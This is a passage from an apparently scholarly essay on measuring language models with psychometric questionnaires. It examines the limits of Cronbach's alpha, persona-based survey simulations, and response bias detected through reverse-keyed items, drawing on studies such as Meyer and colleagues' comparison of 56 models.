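| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
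| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Sixty items, the number the IPIP-NEO-300 has for each trait, produce an alpha of 0.87 when their average correlation is only 0.1. Most researchers would call that alpha good, yet two items that correlate at 0.1 share only 1% of their variance. Thirty items with an average correlation of 0.3 reach 0.93. Adding up many weak indicators does average out their separate errors, but any influence that the items share also accumulates, whether or not it is the construct. An alpha of 0.87 from sixty items is therefore much weaker evidence that the items belong together than the same alpha from five.

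Repetition raises alpha too. Ten items like "I am talkative", "I talk a lot" and "I am a chatty person", with an average correlation of 0.8, would have an alpha of 0.98. But the scale would measure little more than its first item does, and it would leave out the assertiveness and cheerfulness that also belong to extraversion. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, gave a model playing American adults a five-item scale of retirement saving that is nearly as repetitive. Two of its items are "Accumulated substantial savings for retirement" and "Made a conscious effort to save for retirement". With one type of persona, the five items had an average correlation of 0.75 and an alpha of 0.94. The scale's alpha in people was 0.93, so the repetition comes from the questionnaire, not the model.

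### When alpha equals reliability

Alpha equals the reliability of the total score if the errors in different items are unrelated and every item reflects the true score equally strongly. If the errors are unrelated but some items reflect the true score more strongly than others, alpha is lower than the reliability. If the errors are related, alpha can be higher than the reliability, because shared error counts as true score.

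Neither condition requires the scale to measure a single attribute, and a high alpha doesn't show that it does. Suppose five of ten items measure talkativeness and five measure punctuality, with correlations of 0.6 between items in the same group and zero between items in different groups. The average correlation over all 45 pairs is then 0.27, which gives an alpha of 0.78. A researcher who looked only at alpha would accept the ten items as one scale, although the total score combines two unrelated attributes.

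Cronbach's *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests* (1951) introduced alpha and showed that it is the average of the coefficients from every way of splitting a test into halves. The title may have led people to read more into alpha than that. Sijtsma's *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness of Cronbach's Alpha* (2009) argued that alpha is uninformative about a test's internal structure and is also a poor estimate of reliability.

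McDonald's omega drops the requirement that all items be equally good indicators. The researcher fits a model with one common factor and estimates how strongly each item depends on it (the item's loading). Then

ω = (sum of loadings)² / ((sum of loadings)² + sum of error variances)

For four items with a variance of 1 and loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the squared sum of the loadings is 5.76 and the error variances add up to 2.30. Omega is therefore 5.76 / 8.06 = 0.71, while alpha is 0.67. A variant called hierarchical omega counts only the variance from a factor common to all the items, so it is lower for a scale like the one that mixes talkativeness with punctuality.

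Omega estimates reliability better than alpha when items differ in quality, but researchers estimate its loadings from the same correlations across respondents, so it leaves the same question about whose variation the coefficient describes.

### Three kinds of respondent

Some studies treat each model as a respondent. Alpha then measures whether models that rate one agreeableness item higher than other models do also rate the other agreeableness items higher. This is the closest parallel to human testing and suits claims that compare models, but the resulting alpha doesn't describe any single model. If companies train their models to be polite in the same way, the models may differ so little that alpha is low, even if each gives perfectly consistent answers.

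Serapio-García and colleagues had a single model play different characters and treated each character as a respondent, so Cronbach's alpha depends on how the researchers described the characters.

A researcher can also run one model repeatedly under the same prompt and treat each run as a respondent. Alpha then reflects only the variation between runs, and it can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose one model answers each of ten agreeableness items with 4 or 5, independently and with equal probability. Its average stays close to 4.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.16 across runs, but its alpha is about zero because the variations in different items are unrelated. Another model answers 1 to every item in half of its runs and 5 to every item in the other half. Its alpha is 1, although we can't tell from its answers whether it is agreeable. A high alpha across runs means that the model's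 answers to different items rise and fall together, which is better evidence of instability than of a trait. Pooling runs from several models, as Hadar-Shoval and colleagues did, mixes this variation with the differences between the models.

If the model's answers never vary, alpha is undefined, because the formula divides 0 by 0. An undefined alpha differs from an alpha of zero and does not count against the model.

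Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested what they call decision models, which return a probability for each point of a rating scale instead of writing text. The models were supposed to answer a 68-item survey about work as Lithuanian employees. Several of the models were deterministic. Given 100 requests with no description of an employee, each of these returned the same 68 rounded answers every time, so there was no variance from which to compute alpha. The researchers also gave the models the profiles of 100 real employees, including details such as age, education and position. One deterministic model, Clef Flash, then had a median alpha of 0.85 across the survey's 12 subscales, compared with 0.81 for the real employees. The model itself was unchanged, so all the variation behind the 0.85 came from the profiles.

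The amount of detail in a persona also affects alpha. Garzón and colleagues used one model, Qwen3-14B, to repeat an earlier study of 270 American adults. The model answered four retirement scales, rating each item from 1 to 7, under three types of persona. The least detailed gave only age, gender and country. The next added income, education, marital status and employment. The most detailed also included a real person's answers to a national survey, an average of 465 per persona. The table shows alpha for each scale, with the average variance of its items in brackets.

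| Scale | People | Three attributes | Seven attributes | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future time perspective (6 items) | 0.75 | 0.20 (0.13) | 0.71 (0.65) | 0.54 (1.21) |
| Knowledge of retirement planning (6 items) | 0.94 | 0.61 (0.16) | 0.91 (0.80) | 0.92 (1.15) |
| Financial risk tolerance (5 items) | 0.83 | 0.16 (0.35) | 0.81 (1.26) | 0.61 (1.19) |
| Retirement saving (5 items) | 0.93 | 0.78 (0.38) | 0.94 (1.32) | 0.95 (1.85) |

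Qwen3-14B's answers to the same six items about the future have an alpha of 0.20, 0.71 or 0.54, depending on which of the researchers' three populations of characters is used. Each value describes a population, so none of them is the alpha of Qwen3-14B itself.

The richest personas did not produce the highest alphas on every scale. Garzón and colleagues read this as a warning about the seven-attribute personas, whose items they describe as varying together over a narrow range, "a signature of stereotypical response generation". They may be right, but alpha supports this only weakly. On the items about the future, the average correlation was 0.25 for the seven-attribute personas and 0.15 for the survey-based ones. The real people's alpha of 0.75 from six items implies an average correlation of about 0.33, so by this measure the seven-attribute personas were, if anything, slightly less coherent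 than humans.

### Differences between individuals and processes within one

Even a sound alpha from a sensible population reflects how individuals differ from one another, and that pattern need not hold within any one of them. For example, people who exercise a lot tend to have lower resting heart rates than people who don't, but a person's heart rate rises during a run.

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that data on differences between people can support the claim that differences in extraversion lead to differences in answers, but not, without further evidence, the claim that Anna's extraversion produces Anna's answers. The process inside Anna may look nothing like the pattern across people, and it may differ from the process inside her neighbour. Molenaar argues in *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science* (2004)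 that the pattern across people can be expected to match the process within each person only if, roughly, everyone follows the same process and that process stays stable over time. He thought most psychological processes don't meet these conditions.

Psychologists can measure one person repeatedly over weeks to check whether answers that correlate across people also vary together within that person. In persona studies, correlations across characters are even weaker evidence of what happens within the model. Suppose a model plays 1,000 characters who differ neatly in extraversion, and alpha is 0.95. The model may have computed one general level of extraversion for each character and derived every answer from it. It may also have compared each item separately with the character's description, without computing any level of extraversion. If the descriptions are consistent, both processes give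 highly correlated answers and the same alpha.

The first premise of the argument from consistency therefore fails in most papers that draw a conclusion about one model's disposition. Such a conclusion requires repeated observations of that model under changing circumstances, and researchers usually compute alpha without them.

### Human alphas without human answers

Researchers who want language models to stand in for survey participants have good reason to compare the models' alphas with human ones, because the persona is what they intend to measure. Their results also show that alpha captures little of an answer pattern.

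An earlier audit, *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), tested 37 text-generating models on the same Lithuanian survey. The human data came from 263 employees, and each model answered all 68 items in one go for each of 100 real profiles. With the full profiles, alpha was higher than in the human data for 79% of the combinations of model and subscale, by a median of 0.05. But the models used much less of the rating scale. For the typical model, an item's standard deviation was 0.55 times the human value on the work-performance questionnaire and 0.47 times on the work-engagement questionnaire.

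Other statistics showed differences between the model and human data that alpha did not. A simple classifier could separate every model's answer sheets from the human ones almost perfectly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also checked whether subscales that should have been distinct were, using the ratio of correlations between two subscales to correlations within them. They took a ratio of 0.85 or more as a sign that the two are hard to tell apart. On average, 67% of subscale pairs reached that threshold in the model data, compared with 33% in the human data. They therefore scored each model by how far its alpha was from the human alpha, whether above or below it.

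The follow-up study, *Probable but Not Valid*, also compared the employees' answers with artificial ones drawn from a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that reproduces the item distributions and correlations of a real dataset. The method involves no language model, persona or understanding of the questions. Its answer sheets had a median subscale alpha of 0.79, close to the employees' 0.81, and the figure was the same when the copula was fitted only to data from 163 other people. The copula has no attitude to work, so a human-looking alpha is not by itself evidence that whatever produced the answers has the attribute being measured.

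A Korean study, Song and Hong's *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), shows the same thing with a single model and a much larger human sample. It used 14 items about digital skills, such as sending files to other people, with seven for computers and seven for mobile devices. In a national survey, 6,245 adults had answered them on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much"). The researchers had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answer as 1,300 personas whose age, education, region and sex matched the population, sending each item in a separate request.

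| | Computer items, people | Computer items, model | Mobile items, people | Mobile items, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.965 | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| Answers in the lowest category | 21.5% | 0.18% | 13.7% | 0.30% |
| Respondents who chose the lowest category for all seven items | 14.2% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |

The alphas are nearly the same, but people without digital skills are missing from the model's answers. Among adults aged 60 or over with at most a primary education, 86.3% of the real respondents chose "not at all" for every computer item. None of the corresponding personas did. Telling the model more about a person's devices and internet use raised the share of lowest answers only to about 1.3%. When told that the person had not used the internet in the past month, the model mostly answered "not really" instead of "not at all".

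Someone developing the questionnaire from these simulated answers would have made two mistakes, and alpha would not have revealed either. The lowest category looks unnecessary in the model's data, so the developer would probably have merged it with the next one. When Song and Hong tried that on the human data, the share of people at the bottom of the computer scale rose from 13.7% to 25.8%. The developer would also have added only harder items, although the population needed easier ones as well.

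### Whether a narrow range raises alpha

Alpha can stay the same while answers crowd together, because it depends on the ratio of the summed item variances to the variance of the total score. Suppose every answer moves halfway towards the average for its item. Each standard deviation halves, so the item variances and covariances shrink to a quarter of their original size, and so does the total variance. The ratio is therefore unchanged. In the four-item example, the summed item variances fall from 4 to 1 and the total variance falls from 10 to 2.5, so alpha is still 0.80.

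Song and Hong's data follow this pattern closely. On the mobile items, the summed item variances and the total variance were both 0.51 of their human values, and alpha changed by 0.001. On the computer items, the summed item variances were 0.45 of the human value and the total variance was 0.41, so the ratio of item variance to total variance rose by about a tenth. With a human alpha of 0.965, the formula gives 0.945 for this change, and the observed value was 0.944.

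In their audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also argued that the narrow range itself pushes alpha above the human value, because less variable answers are automatically more consistent. The algebra does not support this, because the effect on alpha depends on which part of the variation disappears. In the table below, each of the four items has some variance it shares with the other items and some specific to it.

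| Change to the answers | Shared variance per item | Specific variance per item | Item standard deviation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Both parts shrink equally | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Only the shared part shrinks | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| The specific part shrinks more | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.91 |

The range is narrower in all three changed cases, but alpha stays the same in one, falls in another and rises in the third. In human testing, a narrow range usually lowers alpha. Equally gifted students, for example, differ little in ability but make as many careless mistakes as anyone else, so error accounts for a larger share of the differences in their scores.

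Song and Hong ran a simulation that separates these effects. They used a rating scale model, which gives the probability of each answer from the respondent's skill and the item's difficulty, and estimated its parameters from the human data. They then simulated respondents whose skill had the same average and spread as that of the language model's personas, but who otherwise answered as unpredictably as people do. Alpha fell by about 0.055 on both sets of items. Raising the average without narrowing the spread lowered alpha by only 0.003 or 0.004. The narrower spread should therefore have reduced alpha noticeably, but something else in the language model's actual answers made up for most or all of the loss.

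The model's answers probably contained less noise than people's answers do. When Song and Hong ran 200 personas three times each, a persona's estimated skill varied between runs by only about a third of what the human-based formula implies. Answers to 12 of the 14 items were also more predictable than the formula implies. People with the same overall skill still differ on particular tasks, perhaps because one of them owns a printer. The model seems to have left out much of this variation, so the differences between personas were smaller but more consistent across items.

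The retirement study contradicts the audit's explanation even more directly. The three-attribute personas had by far the narrowest range of answers, with item variances between 0.13 and 0.38, and also the lowest alphas on all four scales. On the six items about the future, 224 of them produced only 27 different answer patterns. Garzón and colleagues suggest in an appendix that large item variances can produce a high alpha from moderate correlations. Their own formula rules this out when the items have equal variances, because alpha then depends only on the number of items and their average correlation.

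Among the 14 decision models, those with a narrower range also tended to have a lower alpha, and the published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.76 between the two. The two versions of Decider had the narrowest range, with item standard deviations at 0.24 of the human value, and median alphas of 0.58 and 0.60. Mercury Decide had the widest range, at 0.59, and shared the highest alpha, 0.88. Rounding probably accounts for part of the relationship, because the figures come from rounded answers. When a model's expected answers barely differ between profiles, rounding makes many of them identical and scatters the rest. Even so, a narrow range doesn't guarantee a high alpha. Among the text-generating models, GPT-5.4 mini had a range of 0.28 and an alpha of 0.72, below the human 0.81. Across all 47 models, the median range was 0.54 and the median alpha was 0.88.

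The audit's observation stands, but its explanation needs changing. Text-generating models often have higher alphas than humans because their items correlate too strongly. A narrow range accompanies these correlations but does not cause them. In the follow-up, the average correlation among all 68 items was 0.36 for the median text-generating model, compared with 0.22 in the sample of human employees. These correlations extended across questionnaires on different subjects. The largest dimension accounted for 49% of the variance in the median model's answers and 28% in the employees'. A profile that suggests a contented manager seems to raise the ratings for engagement, performance and openness to change together, which makes every subscale more consistent and less distinct from the others.

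## Response bias that looks like consistency

Respondents can differ in how they use a rating scale, whatever the items are about. If one leans towards "agree" and another towards "disagree", their answers to all the items will vary together. Psychologists have studied such habits since the 1940s. Messick's encyclopedia article *Response Sets* describes them as stable tendencies that can raise a test's reliability while making its scores harder to interpret, because two people with the same level of a trait then get different scores. Language models can also answer without much regard to content. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2023), cited by Lin, reports that models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

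Part of the second premise of the argument from consistency is that answering habits do not explain why items agree. Meyer and colleagues tested this by splitting each model's answers into a part that depends on the items' content and a part that does not.

### Separating trait from bias

They describe a respondent's answer to an item as

answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

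Keying is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait is the respondent's level of the construct, expressed on the rating scale. The bias is a constant tendency towards high or low answers, and the noise is whatever is specific to a single answer.

Suppose a respondent has a trait level of 4 on a five-point scale, whose midpoint is 3, and a bias that raises every answer by 0.5. Without noise, it answers forward-keyed items with 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 and reverse-keyed items with 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, because the trait moves the two answers in opposite directions.

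Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. Let F be the respondent's mean answer to the forward-keyed items and R its mean answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any reverse scoring. Then

F = trait + bias

R = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias

Subtracting R from F cancels the bias, so half the difference is the trait's distance from the midpoint. Adding them cancels the trait, which leaves the midpoint plus the bias as half the sum. For the respondent above, half the difference is 1 and the midpoint is 3, so the trait is 4. Half the sum is 3.5, so the bias is 0.5.

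Across a group of respondents, the covariance of F and R shows which of the two varies more. The midpoint is the same for everybody, so it drops out:

Cov(F, R) = Cov(trait + bias, −trait + bias)

= −Var(trait) + Cov(trait, bias) − Cov(bias, trait) + Var(bias)

= Var(bias) − Var(trait)

A negative covariance therefore means that respondents differ mostly in the trait, and a positive one that they differ mostly in bias. If trait and bias are unrelated, F and R both have a variance of Var(trait) + Var(bias), and their correlation r gives the share that belongs to bias:

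Var(bias) / (Var(trait) + Var(bias)) = (1 + r) / 2

A correlation of −1 means that all the systematic variation comes from the trait, and +1 means that all of it comes from response bias. At zero, the two contribute equally.

### Two groups with the same alpha

On a hypothetical ten-item scale, the noise in each answer has a variance of 1. In one group of respondents, the trait has a variance of 0.1 and the bias has a variance of 0.9. In another group, these two variances are swapped.

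If all ten items are forward-keyed, trait and bias enter every answer with the same sign. Each item then has a variance of 0.1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2 and each pair of items has a covariance of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, so the average correlation is 0.5 and alpha is 0.91. Swapping the trait and bias variances changes none of these numbers, so a researcher can't tell from this alpha alone whether respondents differ mainly in agreeableness or in their tendency to choose high numbers.

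If five of the items are reverse-keyed, then after reverse scoring the trait has the same sign in all ten answers, but the bias has opposite signs in the two halves. In the group dominated by bias, the 20 same-keyed pairs of items still have a covariance of 1, while the 25 opposite-keyed pairs have a covariance of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The covariances sum to 20 × 1 − 25 × 0.8 = 0, so alpha is 0. In the group dominated by the trait, they sum to 20 × 1 + 25 × 0.8 = 40, the total score has a variance of 20 + 2 × 40 = 100, and alpha is 10/9 × (1 − 20/100) = 0.89.

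| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Alpha, group dominated by bias | Alpha, group dominated by trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

With ten balanced items, alpha is zero only when the bias variance is nine times the trait variance, and it is negative when the ratio is higher.

The balanced score measures the trait much better than the all-forward score does, even though its alpha is zero. Its five positive and five negative biases cancel, which leaves a total with a variance of 10 from the trait and 10 from noise, so it correlates √0.5, or 0.71, with the trait. The all-forward total has a variance of 10 from the trait, 90 from bias and 10 from noise, so it correlates only 0.30 with the trait. The balanced scale's alpha is low because the bias cancels in the total but is still present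 in every answer. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* found the same problem in people. Equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items offset each respondent's bias in the scale scores, but the statistical model of the individual items fitted well only with an added factor for the tendency to agree.

Some common questionnaires lack this check. The Portrait Values Questionnaire has only forward-keyed items, so a high alpha computed from its raw answers could come from either a value or a habit of giving high ratings. Its scoring rule requires subtracting each respondent's average rating, which removes a constant bias from the scores.

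### Fifty-six models on 29 instruments

Meyer and colleagues treated each of 56 instruction-tuned models as one respondent. Forty-six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary models from the Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok families. The IPIP-NEO-300 provided five instruments, one for each Big Five trait, and a comparison sample of 20,993 people. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, which makes the instruments well suited to testing for response bias.

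| Trait | Correlation of F and R, people | All 56 models | 51 models whose answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

People who agree more than others with "I worry about things" tend to agree less with "I keep my cool", but models that agree more with the first statement tend to agree more with the second too. By the formula above, bias accounts for 9% to 16% of the systematic variation between people and 81% to 90% of the variation between models. Leaving out the five models that gave every item the same number lowers the range for models only to about 78% to 87%.

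The researchers then added 24 instruments from a risk-taking battery that 1,507 people had completed. Most are questionnaires, but three are tasks in which the respondent chooses between gambles. Tasks can be keyed too, by making the risky gamble option A in some problems and option B in others. A respondent that likes risk will then switch letters, while one that prefers the letter "B" will keep choosing it.

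The share of reverse-keyed items in these 29 instruments ranges from none to half. For each instrument, Meyer and colleagues computed the average correlation between items after reverse scoring. Across instruments, the correlation between this average and the share of reverse-keyed items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers were more consistent than people's, with an average correlation of 0.61 and alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the models' average correlation fell to about zero and their alpha reached −0.52 on one task, while people's answers remained clearly consistent.

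The correlation of −0.95 describes how closely the instruments follow a line, and a gentle but regular decline could give the same figure. The fall from 0.61 to about zero shows that the effect is large. The 29 instruments come from only 13 questionnaires and tasks, and six of the instruments are subscales of one risk questionnaire, so the published confidence interval of −0.98 to −0.90 is probably too narrow.

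A further problem is that in Decisions from Description, one of the gambling tasks, the position of the risky option is correlated with whether the gamble involves gains or losses. People often avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose, so a model with the same preference would appear to favour a position. The personality results don't depend on this task.

### Prompts, negation and model size

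A preference for high numbers might appear only with one way of asking the questions, so Meyer and colleagues repeated the comparison under ten prompting conditions. They varied whether the model saw earlier items, whether they took its answer from generated text or from the probabilities of the possible answers, and whether the options ran in the usual or reverse order. In some conditions, the models continued from real people's recorded answers. The correlation between reverse keying and consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions, and splitting the models into two groups at 7.5 billion parameters changed it by at most 0.09.

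Earlier answers can still add to the bias when the model can see them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė noticed that a model that settled on a rating early tended to reuse it for items with similar words. But the pattern also appeared when every item had a fresh context, so visible earlier answers can't fully explain it.

Language models often handle negation badly, and many reverse-keyed items contain a "not". A model that overlooked the word would give the same answer to an item and its opposite without preferring any part of the scale. Meyer and colleagues checked this by recomputing the correlations of F and R using only reverse-keyed items without negation. The correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08, which suggests that overlooked negation explains little of the effect. Results from the Barratt impulsiveness questionnaire, which has one explicit negation in 30 items, also suggest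 this.

More capable models are somewhat less biased. Among the open-weight models, bias tended to fall slightly as size increased, but none of the five correlations between bias and the logarithm of the parameter count (−0.14 to −0.25) was statistically significant. The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones, significantly so for agreeableness (p = 0.007) and neuroticism (p = 0.028). The proprietary models' typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

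Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with an average human profile, and by that standard even the proprietary models look clearly biased. The proprietary models' mean absolute bias was 0.23 across the instruments with enough items of both kinds, against 0.48 for the open-weight models and 0.09 for the average person. But averaging people's answers first lets one person's yea-saying cancel another's nay-saying, and no such cancellation occurs for individual models. The comparison with the median person is fairer, though imperfect, because random slips inflate an individual's apparent bias and a model at temperature 0 makes none.

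The evidence about the most capable systems is thin because it comes from only ten proprietary models, each run once under a single prompting condition. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave the BFI-44 to 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and averaged 30 runs of each at temperature 1. Extraversion had an alpha of 0.17 on the full scale and 0.93 on its forward-keyed items alone, as the decomposition predicts for models that differ mainly in response bias.

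Contreras attributes the low alpha to the gap between the models' average scores on forward-keyed items (3.89) and reverse-keyed items (3.26). An average gap cannot lower alpha by itself, because a response bias that all models share equally adds nothing to any variance, so the models must also have differed in how biased they were. He then used only the forward-keyed extraversion items in the rest of the study, which restores a high alpha by removing the items that had exposed the problem.

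The other four traits came out differently, with alphas of 0.78 for openness, 0.72 for conscientiousness, 0.63 for agreeableness and 0.80 for neuroticism, all with mixed keying. Neuroticism is the most informative because it has the same keying as extraversion, with three of eight items reversed. Of the 28 pairs of items on each scale, 13 have the same keying and 15 have opposite keying, so bias alone would make alpha slightly negative. An alpha of 0.80 requires models to differ in how they respond to the content. Among these newer models, then, the share of reverse-keyed items does not determine how consistent a scale looks. The near-perfect relationship that Meyer and colleagues found may partly reflect the many small models in their sample.

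### The direction of the bias

The best-known response bias in people is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Meyer and colleagues found that some models lean towards agreement and others towards disagreement, although training that rewards a model for pleasing its users might be expected to produce acquiescence. Each model's lean was fairly stable within one questionnaire, but less stable between questionnaires and gambling tasks.

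Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found no general tendency to say yes either. He had five models classify passages, mostly from legal documents, and varied the question. One version offered two named options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked the model to answer yes or no, either to "Is this clause valid?" or to a question about whether it agreed or disagreed that the clause was valid. Braun concluded that in English the models are biased toward the word "no", whichever answer it stands for.

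His own counts better fit a different pattern, in which all five models accepted the first option less often when asked whether they agreed or disagreed with it than when they chose between two names. GPT-4o, for example, chose the first option 63% of the time, but accepted it 42% of the time by saying "yes" when asked if it agreed and 43% of the time by saying "no" when asked if it disagreed. A liking for the word "no" should have pushed the last figure above 63%. The models may be reluctant to endorse a statement, or they may have favoured whichever option came first in the neutral question. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern, so neither habit is a general property of language models.

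### What a small trait variance leaves open

The bias share describes differences between models, so a trait that all models have to the same degree adds nothing to it. Suppose three models give the following average answers to an agreeableness scale.

| | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.6 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 4.4 | 1.4 | 4.5 | −0.1 |
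| Model C | 4.2 | 1.2 | 4.5 | −0.3 |

Bias accounts for all the variation between these three models, yet all clearly distinguish agreeable from disagreeable statements and describe themselves as very agreeable. Such a case is realistic. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* reports that seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than a group of 70 people did.

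This doesn't seem to have happened with most of the 56 models. Their estimated traits lay close to the midpoint on all five dimensions, rather than at a shared high level. A midpoint estimate could come from a moderately agreeable respondent or from one that ignores the content of the items, since both give F and R values that are close together. The large biases make the second explanation more likely for many of these models, but the estimate alone isn't enough to tell which is correct.

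The part of the variation between models that Meyer and colleagues label "trait", the remaining 10% to 19%, includes the effect of anything that makes a model answer opposite items in opposite ways. A bias toward flattering answers does this, since the flattering answer is low for "I worry about things" and high for "I keep my cool". The 10% to 19% is therefore an upper limit on what the intended traits contribute, at least if the measurement model is right.

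Models can react differently to content even where their personality scores hardly show it. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 attributes, such as how exciting or how moral each word is. They split the ratings into the reaction to each word that all the models shared, each model's constant tendency to rate high or low, each model's particular reaction to each word, and noise. The particular reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for association with a gender. A model's deviations on one attribute were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 than from other models' deviations.

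Models therefore have stable differences that a constant bias can't explain, but the method removes only a constant bias. If one model spreads its ratings more widely over the scale than another, the method will count some of that difference as a reaction to particular words. Even a real difference in how exciting models rate the word "harbour" is not a personality trait.

The result about bias has little bearing on alphas computed across personas. When a single model plays every persona, a bias it has under every prompt is the same in each row of data, so it cannot make items vary together. Flan-PaLM 540B's high alphas on the nearly balanced IPIP-NEO-300 must therefore come from answers that depend on the content of the items. The negative alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues found for some base models look more like a result of bias. Those models may have favoured high numbers in some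 of the 25 prompt formats and low numbers in others.

### Are reverse-keyed items a fair test?

Reverse-keying assumes that a reversed item measures the same construct as a forward-keyed one, but in the opposite direction. Many researchers doubt this even for people. The guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* advise using reversed items sparingly, because they confuse some respondents, separate high from low scorers less well, and can create a second factor that reflects only the wording.

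van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, go further and recommend wording all items in the same direction. They analysed the answers of 700 patients with inflammatory bowel disease to a questionnaire with ten items about fatigue and ten about fitness. Pairs with opposite wording but nearly the same content, such as "Physically I feel only able to do a little" and "Physically I can take on a lot", did not correlate more strongly than pairs with the same wording and slightly different content. Between 2% and 10% of the patients gave answers to the matched opposites that were at least three points apart after reverse scoring. A patient who agrees with both statements may be acquiescent, inattentive or confused, and the answers don't show which.

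That ambiguity applies to models too. A large half-sum shows that a model's answers fail to reverse when the items do, but not why. Still, the recommendation to drop reversed items would be bad advice for language models. Van Sonderen and colleagues concede that without such items nobody can distinguish an acquiescent respondent from one who means every answer. Researchers can reasonably accept that limitation with people, whose answers depend mainly on the items' content anyway, but the correlations of F and R show that they can't assume the same of models.

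Models may find reversed items harder. In the audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, models' answers differed from human answers slightly more on reverse-keyed items than on forward-keyed ones. This difference was about a third as large as the one associated with the survey's only seven-point questionnaire. An effect of that size could add somewhat to the bias estimates but seems too small to turn a correlation of −0.82 into one of +0.68.

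Items written as opposites are rarely exact opposites. Someone can worry about things and still keep their cool. If they agree with both statements, they are describing themselves accurately, but the half-sum counts this as bias. *Measuring single constructs by single items* notes more generally that balanced keying cancels acquiescence completely only under improbable assumptions, for example that both kinds of item provoke it equally. If one set of items is easier to agree with, every respondent's estimated bias shifts by the same amount. The shift doesn't change the correlation between F and R, so the comparison of people with models still holds. It matters more for a claim about how biased one particular model is.

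### Reading one model's answers

The 84% figure for neuroticism is the share of the differences among 56 models that is due to bias, so it can't be applied to a single model's score. F and R, however, can be computed for one model. Suppose two models both average 4.4 on the forward-keyed agreeableness items. The first averages 2.0 on the reverse-keyed items, which gives an estimated trait of 4.2 and a bias of 0.2. The second averages 4.2 on those items, which gives an estimated trait of 3.1 and a bias of 1.3. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would give both models the same score. Including the reverse-keyed items shows that the second model agrees with nearly everything, while the first model's agreeableness score remains high.

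Researchers could report F and R separately, without collecting more data, whenever a questionnaire has items of both kinds. When a paper gives only the total, simple arithmetic can sometimes show whether response bias explains the score. The agreeableness scale of the BFI-44 has five forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed items, so a model that answered 5 to everything would score (5 × 5 + 4 × 1) / 9 = 3.2. Sakai and colleagues reported 4.27 for GPT-5. A constant bias towards high numbers could not have produced that score, so the model must have been responding to what the items said.

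## Recognising what an item measures

GPT-5's agreeableness score shows that the model responded to what the items said, but a respondent can do that without describing itself. A job applicant who reads "has a forgiving nature" knows which answer the employer hopes for. If the applicant answers every item this way, the answers will be consistent whether or not the applicant is forgiving. Reverse-keyed items don't expose this, because the applicant also knows to disagree with unflattering descriptions.

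Transparent wording, memorisation and socially desirable answering can each occur without the others. An item has transparent wording if its text reveals the construct to any competent reader, even one who has never seen the questionnaire. A model has memorised a questionnaire if it learned the items, and perhaps the scoring key, from its training text. It answers in a socially desirable way if it picks the answers that people approve of. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes Edwards's 1953 definition of social desirability as the relationship between how desirable people judge a trait to be and how likely respondents are to claim it. A model could have memorised the BFI-44 and still describe itself accurately, and it could deny that it "worries a lot" without having any concept of neuroticism.

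### Answers that shift towards the approved end

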